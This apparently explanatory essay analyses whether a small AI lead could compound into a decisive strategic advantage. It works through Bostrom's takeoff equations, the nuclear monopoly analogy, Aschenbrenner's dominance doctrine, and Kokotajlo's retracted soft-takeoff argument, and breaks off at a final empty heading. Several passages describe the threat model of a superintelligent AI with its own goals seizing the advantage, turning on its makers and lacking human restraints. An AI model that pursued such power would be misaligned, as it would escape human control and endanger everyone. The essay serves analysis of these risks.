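# Decisive Strategic Advantage from a Compounding Lead in AI

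## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and how was the claim first argued?

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from writing about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" a project that develops machine intelligence "to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom and a number of later writers think that a company or country only slightly ahead in AI could gain such an advantage through recursive self-improvement, because AI systems may come to do the research that makes the next AI systems better. Each improvement would then speed up the next, and a small lead could become overwhelming before any rival caught up.

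The definition is about what the holder could do. A government that was able to conquer the world and stayed at home would still have the advantage. It is also relative to the competition. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough. The same entry warns that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. (Major strategic advantage is a weaker notion, for an actor with enough power to do catastrophic harm and too little to rule.)

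If a holder fully used the advantage, the result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The concept requires only that this agency be able to solve any major problem of global coordination, so his examples include a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, and even a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves.

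In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first post in a series on how an actor might gain the advantage, Pimpale prefers a definition under which an actor has it only with both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. A pathogen that would kill 99 per cent of humanity might then give the advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, since the democracy would never release it. This definition makes sense for listing threats, but it is less useful for judging whether a lead in AI compounds into dominance, because an election or a coup can change political will while the capability stays the same. Bostrom's definition separates capability from will, which matters in his discussion of the early nuclear age.

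The idea is older than the term. Pimpale traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be better at designing machines, so each could build a smarter successor until people were far behind. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the idea in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, added the worry that a self-improving system might race ahead within days, perhaps hours. He also coined the phrase "pivotal act" for using a trustworthy AI to halt all competing AI projects, which is roughly what the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could do. In his 2005 essay *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom had already considered a permanent world government made possible by AI. In his 2014 book, he argued from the speed of AI progress to the size of the leader's lead.

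### How fast a machine might pass human level

In chapter 4 of the book, Bostrom asks how long a machine of roughly human intelligence would take to become vastly superhuman. He calls this transition the takeoff. It starts when a system matches an ordinary adult who has the usual books and tools, and ends at "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In chapter 5 he shifts these boundaries slightly, counting weeks as fast and "many years" as slow.

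His tool for estimating the speed is a ratio:

$$\text{Rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{Optimisation power}}{\text{Recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. When it is high, a lot of work produces only a small gain. He concedes that the formula stays qualitative until someone finds a way to measure its quantities, but it is useful for separating the effort people and machines put in from the difficulty of the problem. That difficulty can rise or fall as the work proceeds. He compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges go in easily, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain.

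Recalcitrance might be low just around human level for several reasons. One missing insight might hold back an otherwise complete design, so that the system leaps ahead once a researcher finds it. Hardware might also be cheap to add. For a million dollars, a team could scale up a program that runs on a personal computer by a factor of thousands, although it could not do the same with a program that already fills a supercomputer. The system might also gain knowledge quickly by reading. Bostrom imagines one that understands text as well as a ten-year-old child, reads at machine speed, and masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. He calls such unused reserves of hardware and knowledge an "overhang".

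The reserves are a weak point in the argument. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, set out the case for a quick takeoff as numbered steps in *Superintelligence 6*. A commenter beneath the post asks why a team straining to reach human level would have left cheap hardware and free text unused. Later practice supports the objection about text. Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use much of the public internet at the start of training, so this reserve is largely used up before any takeoff begins.

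A quick takeoff does not depend on easy gains, however, since the top of the fraction can grow as well. Bostrom splits it into three parts:

$$O = O_{\text{system}} + O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

These are the efforts of the AI system itself, the team that runs it, and everybody else whose work the team can use, such as chip makers and academic computer scientists. At first, nearly all the effort comes from people. They work harder as the system begins to look promising, and investors pay for more researchers and computers. If the system then becomes good enough at AI research, its own contribution exceeds the other two combined, a point he calls the crossover. After that, every gain in capability also increases the effort behind the next gain. An intelligence explosion may follow, in which recursive self-improvement makes capability grow at an accelerating rate.

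A product reaches the crossover only if it does most of the work that goes into making it, and ordinary tools are very far from that. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making it 10 per cent faster to find something on the internet. Google's own staff also search the internet, for perhaps a couple of minutes a day, or half a per cent of their working hours. The improvement saves them about 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is negligible feedback.

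Bostrom gives two small calculations of what happens beyond that point. Suppose that recalcitrance is a constant, $k$, and that the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence $I$. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{k}, \qquad I = A e^{t/k}$$

This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same length of time. Now let recalcitrance fall as the system improves, in proportion to $1/I$. He gets this from a rough history of computing. If a constant outside effort $c$ doubles capability every 18 months, then each unit of effort must be buying more improvement than the last, and $dI/dt = cI$. Once the system adds its own effort to that of the humans, the equation becomes

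$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

At the crossover $I$ equals $c$, so the total effort is twice what the humans supply alone. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and at 18 months the formula gives infinity, though he notes that physical limits would bend the curve before then. Both cases include the feedback loop, but only the falling recalcitrance turns steady doubling into an explosion. He has no measurements of recalcitrance past human level, so its fall there is an extrapolation. He presents the figures as illustrations, and concludes from the chapter as a whole only that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one.

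Grace writes in *Superintelligence 6* that she does not think the argument holds. She finds its most disputable step in the period between human level and the crossover. The argument requires either that progress is already explosive during that period or that the crossover is close to human level. She also checked one case of the idea that attention and money speed up a technology. Public funding for renewable energy in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but the graphs of technical progress showed little change, and some were close to straight lines. This is a single case, and she looked only at the graphs, but it is more evidence than the book offers on the point.

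### From a head start to an overwhelming lead

A quick takeoff gives no one an advantage if everyone takes off together, so in chapter 5 Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next one. For example, the lag could stay fixed at six months while the takeoff gets longer.

If the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader will have had a superintelligence for about five and a half months by the time the follower's system reaches human level, so the two takeoffs don't overlap.

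If the takeoff lasts a year and the follower starts six months after the leader, their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, but the follower doesn't reach its crossover until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the three months before the follower's explosive phase begins to disable the follower.

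If the takeoff lasts ten years, a six-month lead is a twentieth of it. With the same proportions as before, the crossover comes after seven and a half years. When the leader finishes, the follower is two years past its own crossover and six months from the end. Bostrom expects several projects to go through a takeoff this slow concurrently, with none far enough ahead to dominate. The leader's capability lead when it finishes, meaning how much better its systems are than the follower's, depends on how steeply capability rises in the final stretch. Bostrom gives no figure for this lead.

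In the one-year case, he explains why a frontrunner might win without a fast takeoff. The outcome depends on how close together the projects are when they come out of the takeoff. He compares them to two cyclists climbing a steep hill a short distance apart. The leader reaches the top first and speeds up on the way down, so the gap widens while the other is still climbing.

How long are real lags? Bostrom looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed in the twentieth century.

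| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lag in months, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

He describes the lags as very approximate. The lag for the fusion bomb does not match his own dates, which are less than two years apart, so it must be based on a different Soviet test. He draws a rule of thumb from the list that strategically important projects are a few months to a few years apart, a gap longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

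One can take the comparison further than he does. In his one-year takeoff, the final run lasts three months, so a leader more than three months ahead finishes before the follower reaches the crossover. Five of the six lags are long enough, and only the one-month lag in human spaceflight is too short. If the takeoff instead lasts ten years in the same proportions, the threshold rises to thirty months. The lags for the fission bomb and the multiple-warhead missile still exceed it, as does the lag for the fusion bomb if one accepts the 36-month figure. On this arithmetic, a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee a close finish, since a leader might be as far ahead as the United States was in 1945. However, the proportions are invented, and six races between the same two countries are a small sample, drawn entirely from physical technologies.

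Mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison to AI, and some have been kept secret for years. Academic researchers published two of the basic methods of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. Large software projects would be a closer comparison still, but Bostrom found it hard to give clear examples, because companies release software in instalments and rival products do different things.

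In practice followers learn from leaders, which the argument so far leaves out. Diffusion, the spread of ideas and technology by publication, trade, copying, staff moves or theft, slows the rate at which a leader pulls ahead. Spies and public information shortened some of the lags in the table. A rival that merely learns something works also knows it is worth attempting. Over the long run the gaps have been shrinking. China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years, whereas the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States.

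Bostrom answers that diffusion may weaken as the gap grows, just as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the leader's slipstream. A follower that is too far behind may be unable to absorb the leader's work because it lacks the tools that work depends on. The leader may also get better at preventing leaks, or may sabotage its competitors. If AIs make up much of the workforce, rivals have fewer employees to poach or bribe. Bostrom adds that even a rival with a clear view of the leader's work might need many months to switch to a better approach. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) doubts this last point, asking why a government that could see the leader's code would not simply run it. Another reader replies that the follower might take a while to accept that its own method was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. Neither reason seems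 enough to cause a delay of many months, at least for a government that has stolen a finished system.

Grace adds in the same discussion that before the crossover, by definition, most of the improvement in the leading system comes from outside it, and she takes the main source to be the rest of the world. That suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast during that period, so a project could hardly pull away through progress that everyone shares.

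Bostrom does not rule out that the leader could be a small team or even a single programmer, if the last missing idea turns out to be simple. But the people who build a system may not be the ones who control it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It answered to the army, which answered to the government, which ultimately answered to American voters, then about a tenth of the world's adults. Bostrom expects that a state would try to nationalise a project on its territory if its officials concluded in time that the project was close to a takeoff.

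### The American nuclear monopoly and the reasons for restraint

To consider whether the holder of such an advantage would use it to set up a singleton, Bostrom turns to a case he calls vaguely analogous. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. He thinks that during those years, and for a while after them, it possibly held a "decisive military advantage" or could have gained one.

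The United States could have exploited its nuclear monopoly in two ways. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and then threatened or carried out a first strike against the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, argued for launching or threatening such a strike. Alternatively, the United States could have traded its monopoly for a strong international government. It tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch plan, under which a United Nations agency would have taken charge of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the other members could easily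 outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

Pimpale reports that between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s several hawks, some of them senior officers, pressed for a preventive war, but that the idea got no further than a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower balked at the number of dead: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

Bostrom gives several general reasons why people in that position hold back. One is that they are averse to risk. A person will not usually bet all her money on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not gamble its whole territory on a one-in-ten chance of a territory ten times the size. Some decision makers also rule out certain acts on moral grounds, whatever the payoff, and some stop looking for more once they have enough. Another reason is uncertainty. Successful revolutions often fail to bring what their leaders promised,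 and it is hard to take an irreversible, unprecedented step without knowing what will happen.

Members of the group may also have to fear one another. Suppose a hundred people could seize power together, but sixty of them could do it alone and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Each of the hundred therefore has reason to fear being on the wrong side of a later split, and to leave the existing rules alone. Finally, seizing power would do moral, human and economic harm, which in a nuclear war of conquest would have been almost unthinkable.

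The case is good evidence of restraint only if the United States could have dominated the world, which is doubtful. A commenter under Grace's post points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from the loss of much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. If the United States had destroyed a few Soviet cities with the handful of bombs that existed in 1945, the Red Army might have advanced across the rest of Europe. The American government may have held back partly because it was not sure of winning, and in that case we could infer little about how someone who was sure would act.

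Bostrom expects less restraint in future, because the drawbacks of using an advantage shrink as the advantage grows. He imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their people to disarm voluntarily. If an AI system with its own goals held the advantage, it might lack most of the restraints that humans have. It need not be averse to risk or feel bound by rules, it might see the consequences more clearly, and as a single agent it would have no internal factions to fear.

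### Who makes the claim today

The best-known recent statement is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He writes about countries, chiefly the United States and China, whereas Bostrom wrote mostly about projects. His central comparison is with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops were dug in. The American-led coalition was roughly equal in size, but its weapons were twenty to thirty years more advanced. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of "a year or two or three" on superintelligence could be as decisive.

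This comparison rests on his assumption that superintelligent researchers would squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would equal at least twenty or thirty years of progress at today's pace, which is the gap between the coalition and Iraq. If armies acquired new weapons only three times as fast as they do now, the same lead would equal six to nine years, and the comparison would fail. The coalition had also already built its weapons and practised with them, so invention alone would not reproduce its edge. He acknowledges that unknown scientific limits and many frictions could slow things down, but he thinks the advantage does not require godlike advances. He also thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, because months might separate human-level systems from far superhuman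 ones. He thinks the advantage would probably hold even against a country with nuclear weapons.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps and places Aschenbrenner's view in the "dominance doctrine". (One of the other camps expects humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI, and the other expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and political order.) According to this doctrine, AI systems will take over most of the work of AI research, after which any lead can only grow, and at an increasing rate. The leader will apply its AI to weapons and defences, including drone swarms, missile shields and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It can then neutralise its opponents with little harm to itself and stop their AI programmes, by threat or by force.

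Some proponents favor negotiation over attack. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States first secure a clear lead and then use it to bring other countries into a nonproliferation regime. His proposal resembles the Baruch Plan, but with the United States in a stronger bargaining position.

Executives of AI companies have made similar claims. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". This is weaker than Bostrom's definition, since a durable advantage can fall well short of world domination. Amadori and colleagues also quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. This is one of the few versions of the claim with a date, and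 the next generations of models will test it.

The claim has also reached governments, often without the term "decisive strategic advantage". According to Pimpale, it is a background assumption in much of AI policy, largely because of Aschenbrenner's influence. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration writes of a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

The modern version of the argument, the dominance doctrine, differs from Bostrom's original in two respects. Bostrom treated diffusion as a force that works against the leader and might or might not weaken, whereas under the dominance doctrine the gap only grows. He also took seriously the possibility that the superintelligence would turn against its makers and hold the advantage itself. The dominance doctrine assumes that the operators will keep control, and Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as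 what separates the doctrine from the expectation of human extinction.

### The premises

New technologies do not usually let a small group take over the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's post, observes that they spread to everyone or, in wartime, to a whole country or coalition. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage from AI therefore has to show why AI is an unusual technology. The argument for that depends on the following premises:

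1. AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, so that there is a crossover at all.
2. Past the crossover, recalcitrance stays low enough for progress to accelerate, in spite of diminishing returns and limited computing power.
3. The leader's head start is long compared with the steep part of the takeoff.
4. Diffusion is too slow to close the gap.
5. The leader outgrows all the others together, including any coalition that they form against it.
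6. A lead in AI turns into a lead in usable power, and does so quickly enough to overcome rivals that have nuclear weapons and advanced AI of their own.
7. Rivals who see what is coming do not stop the leader first.
8. The leader keeps control of its systems and acts as a single unit.

The list leaves out willingness to use the advantage because that matters only for the further step to a singleton. The last premise is easy to overlook. Grace notes that copies of one AI program might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity, yet give nobody a decisive advantage if they worked for different owners with different aims.

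Proponents are not equally confident in all eight. Aschenbrenner is nearly as worried about the fourth as his critics are. He argues that the United States is about to give away its lead, because security at American AI companies is so poor that China could easily steal their key methods, or the finished systems, and start its own intelligence explosion.

The premises are also not independent, because several of them depend on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasted only a few days, these premises would all hold, since nobody could copy the leader's work, assemble a coalition or organise an attack in that time. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote when such a fast takeoff still seemed plausible. Pimpale thinks large language models have made it much less likely, because each new generation needs a long training run, and that reaching strong superintelligence would now take months to years at best.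 Rivals can do all of these things in that time, so the premises about copying, coalitions and interference would each need separate evidence.

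## Does a lead grow or shrink when everyone is accelerating?

A company's lead in AI can be measured in capability, as the gap at a given moment, or in time, as how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures both for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability. Eight points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

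While progress is steady, the choice of measure makes little difference. When progress speeds up, a lead can grow by one measure while staying the same or shrinking by the other, and much of the disagreement about compounding leads comes from confusing the two measures.

The time lead is easier to interpret because it is the same on any scale. The capability lead depends on what is measured. Suppose the leader's system makes one mistake in 10,000 tasks and the follower's makes one in 100. The leader's system goes a hundred times longer between mistakes, but its success rate is 99.99 per cent against 99 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a similar example from chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but the usual rating scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The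 ratios below therefore show how a lead changes over time, and a ratio of 13 does not mean thirteen times the power.

### What a constant delay is worth

Suppose the follower traces the leader's curve exactly, with a delay $d$. If $A(t)$ is the leader's capability at time $t$, the follower's is $A(t-d)$, and the time lead is always $d$. The capability lead, as a ratio, is

$$R(t) = \frac{A(t)}{A(t-d)}, \qquad \ln R(t) = \int_{t-d}^{t} g(s)\,ds$$

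where $g(s)$ is the proportional growth rate at time $s$. The right-hand equation gives the general rule: the ratio is simply the growth the leader has had during the last $d$. It widens when the growth rate is rising, holds steady when the rate is constant, and narrows when the rate falls.

Under exponential growth the rate is a constant $g$, so the ratio stays at $e^{gd}$. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.19 times as capable as the follower, and it will still do so in ten years. The absolute gap grows, but only in proportion to their capabilities.

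Under hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with capability. In the simplest case $dA/dt = kA^2$, which gives $A = 1/[k(T-t)]$, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date $T$. (Bostrom's equation with falling recalcitrance approaches this form once the system's own effort dwarfs that of the humans.) The follower's curve is the same with $d$ added to the time remaining, so

$$R(t) = \frac{T-t+d}{T-t} = 1 + \frac{d}{T-t}$$

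The table sets $d$ at three months and the leader's level a year before $T$ at 1.

| Months before $T$ | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 3 months |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 3 months |
| 0.25 | 48 | 3.7 | 13 | 3 months |

The follower makes no mistakes here. Its capability more than quadruples over the period, and it is never more than three months behind the leader. But it still falls from near parity to a thirteenth of the leader's level, mostly in the last month.

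How steeply the ratio climbs depends on the strength of the feedback. Ord describes the usual family of models, $dA/dt = kA^r$, in which $r = 1$ gives exponential growth and any larger $r$ gives a hyperbola. For $r$ above 1 the ratio becomes

$$R(t) = \left(1 + \frac{d}{T-t}\right)^{1/(r-1)}$$

With $r = 1.5$ the last ratio in the table would be 169, and with $r = 3$ it would be 3.6. The ratio is smaller for the larger $r$ because more of the explosion happens in the final instant. If $r$ is below 1, the lead shrinks and the ratio falls towards 1. Under linear growth, for example, a leader that starts three months early is twice as capable as the follower six months after its own start, but only 11 per cent more capable after thirty months. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* applies the same reasoning to national economies.

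Ord argues that real feedback loops would rarely produce a curve that reaches infinity. Each trip around the loop takes some time, which he calls the generation time, because somebody or something has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. If the generation time has a minimum, which he thinks is very likely, only a finite number of improvements fit into any period. Each improvement is also finite, so capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however large the improvements are. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system. Better training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

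A lead can widen even if capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, though, because a rising growth rate is enough. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would follow $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months. On that curve, the leader would have 1.6 times the capability of a rival three months behind in month 3, 3.9 times in month 6 and 23 times in month 12.

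We can also count a capability lead in generations. If a new generation takes six months and the follower is three months behind, the leader and follower have systems of the same generation half the time. If the generation time drops to a week, the same three-month lag puts the follower thirteen generations behind.

Ord guesses that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again but much faster, and eventually capability levels off. If, for illustration, capability doubles every year in the human phase and every month in the automated phase, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.19 times as capable as its rival at the start. That ratio rises to 8 while research is being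 automated and stays there through the fast exponential phase, so it grows only during the changeover from human to machine speed. Ord says self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, though he does not model two competitors.

### A ceiling turns the advantage into a window

Nobody in this debate expects capability to grow forever. Suppose the growth in the table stops abruptly at a level of 48, which the leader reaches a quarter of a month before $T$, when it is 13 times as capable as the follower. The leader stays at 48 while the follower keeps growing, so the ratio falls to 9 after one month, 5 after two and 1 after three, when the follower reaches 48 exactly $d$ after the leader did. If growth slowed gradually instead, the ratio would start to fall before the leader had fully levelled off, but the follower would still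 reach the limit about $d$ later.

The leader therefore has a window roughly as long as its original time lead, though the exact length depends on how much more capable than the follower it needs to be. If being twice as capable is enough to overpower the follower, the window in this example lasts five and a half months, because it opens well before the leader reaches the ceiling. If the leader has to be five times as capable, the window lasts two and a half months, and if it has to be ten times as capable, less than a month. The leader must take any action against its rival, including stopping the rival's research, within that time.

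This calculation assumes that both sides meet the same ceiling, which may be wrong. Ord lists several places where growth could stop. Some are the same for everyone, such as the limits of what even a perfect reasoner could work out. Others depend on the chip design, family of algorithms or stock of training data, so a leader with better chips or data could level off higher than its follower. The ratio would then settle above 1. The calculation also counts only the AI systems, and leaves out factories and weapons that the leader builds during the window and will still have when it closes.

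### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

The case for a decisive strategic advantage is easy to make when rivals trail by a fixed delay during a very steep takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a gradual takeoff could produce one too. For the sake of argument, he accepts Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with growth spread over many companies and countries. He still puts the chance that a single project gains the ability to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

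Kokotajlo imagines rating countries for war the way chess players are rated, where a player 400 points ahead wins about nine games in ten. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world had been around 1910. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. His evidence is that weapons went out of date very fast. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once there were iron-hulled steamships, and those ships were obsolete a decade or so later. A fighter plane could keep shooting down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. Small, advanced countries also conquered much larger ones in the colonial period.

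He argues that if thirty years was enough then, the lead needed should shrink in proportion as progress speeds up. At ten times the speed it would be three years, and at a hundred times it would be just under four months.

The thirty-year figure is uncertain, and Kokotajlo says that he is no historian. It is based more on comparing weapons than on comparing whole wars. A German army sent back to 1910 would have needed fuel and spare parts that the industry of 1910 could hardly supply. The figure also comes from great powers, which were already a sizeable part of the world they would have had to conquer. A company with a thirty-year lead would start out much smaller. Christiano accepted the argument for countries but not for companies. He agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo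 answers that a company does not have to fight its government if it can take it over from inside, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology.

The other half of the argument is about how a project could get so far ahead and stay there. Kokotajlo uses a toy model in which many projects discover ideas, and each can publish an idea or hoard it. Every project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard can use the most ideas, even if the other projects together discover far more. It also makes discoveries slightly faster than the runner-up, so the gap between their hoards grows.

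Diffusion reduces the store of technology a leading project keeps to itself, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up by much less than a factor of ten or a hundred, since the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still lagged by four years. He also thought investors could fund a leading project for about five years without it selling its best work. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit at the time and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year. Britain had tried to hoard its early industrial technology by law and failed, because entrepreneurs and spies smuggled blueprints and know-how past customs officers. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks much more than a single project does, and that Britain would have had to keep its secrets for thirty years.

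He ends with a scenario in which the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The leader is a year ahead of the next company, but leaks and sales cut this to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He writes that six months would then be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, which requires progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he started from, six months would be like 5 to 50 years, so at the slow end of Christiano's range the lead in this scenario falls well short of thirty years.

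### The mistake about hoarded ideas

In 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). Critics had attacked his claim that a project could keep its lead for several years, but he said none of them had found the actual error in his argument. He had measured the lead in hoarded ideas in one place and in clock time in another, as if the two were interchangeable. When everyone discovers ideas ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

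He explains this with two identical cars that speed up one after the other on a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but if one entered the ramp three seconds before the other, it is still three seconds ahead on the motorway. The same happens if every project hoards all its ideas. Each project then speeds up only through its own work, so the follower repeats the leader's progress and the time lead stays fixed.

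Now suppose the leader makes only 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research. Public research then acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of the acceleration. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

Some invented numbers make the effect clear. Say that public research produces 90 ideas a year, the leader adds 10 of its own and hoards them, and the follower discovers nothing for itself. If the leader has a hoard of 270 ideas, the follower needs three years to gather as many. Then all research becomes ten times as fast, so the public supplies 900 ideas a year. The same 270 ideas are now worth

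$$\frac{270}{900} = 0.3 \text{ years}$$

The leader's own research is also ten times as fast and adds 100 ideas a year to the hoard, but after three years the lead is still only 570/900, or about 0.6 years. At these rates, the leader would need another 2,430 hoarded ideas, or 24 years of work, to be three years ahead again. The example favors the leader, since a real follower would make some discoveries too.

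Kokotajlo's earlier step makes this a bigger problem for his conclusion than it first appears. At normal speed, a project with a three-year lead would need a thirty-year lead to dominate. If every project moves ten times faster, it needs only a three-year lead, but its own lead shrinks to 0.3 years, so it still has only a tenth of what it needs. In his words, keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is "almost as hard as growing a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead" in the twentieth century. In a reply beneath the review, he adds that this automatic shrinking makes a decisive advantage unlikely to the extent that the takeoff is spread over many projects.

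Whether a time lead holds or shrinks depends on where the acceleration comes from. If a project's speed depends on how capable its own systems are, the follower speeds up only when it reaches the same capability, and the time lead holds. If speed depends on the calendar date, because everyone uses the same published research and commercial tools, the follower speeds up at the same moment as the leader and the time lead shrinks. In Bostrom's formula, the first source of acceleration is the effort of the project and its AI, and the second is the effort of the rest of the world. The second is probably stronger before the crossover, as Grace argued, and the first is stronger after it by definition.

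A leader could therefore lose part of its time lead before the crossover and keep the rest through the explosion. Suppose it is seven months ahead, and shared progress becomes three times as fast before its own systems take over. Its lead would then be about 2.3 months when it enters the steep phase. On the hyperbola used above, it would be about 10 times as capable as its follower a quarter of a month before $T$, compared with 29 times if it had kept the full seven months.

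### What survives of the argument

Kokotajlo still defends two of his steps, that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during a takeoff of this speed and that leads of this length are common today. Epoch's figures support the second, but only at the bottom of the range. By the thirty-year yardstick, a lead of seven months is decisive only if progress is about 51 times as fast as in the industrial era, and four months only if it is 90 times as fast. At a tenfold speed-up, even the fourteen months that once separated China from the United States would be far too short. In *AI 2027*, a later scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, the leader's competitors are three to nine months behind, so its lead would be decisive only with a speed-up of 40 to 120 times. A company that keeps its best systems to itself may be further ahead than comparisons of released models show, so these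 thresholds could be somewhat too high.

He also suggests that the takeoff could be uneven. If a single corporation did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough. He gives no calculation, but the numbers above allow a rough test. If the public supplies 70 ideas a year and the leader 30, a hoard of 210 ideas is again worth three years. After a tenfold speed-up the lead drops to 0.3 years, as before. It then recovers to about 1.6 years after three years, and to the full three years after a little more than six. A larger share of the research therefore helps a lot, but at constant rates the lead still takes years to recover. A leader whose growing hoard also made its own research faster would recover sooner.

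A reader of the review raised a more basic question, whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that power comes from being years ahead, but that the number of years needed shrinks as progress speeds up, which is a roundabout way of saying that power comes from ideas. He wanted data on whether the lead needed for dominance has fallen in proportion to the rise in new ideas per year. Neither had any, so the conversion from thirty years to three remains a conjecture.

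### Do leaks and copying speed up too?

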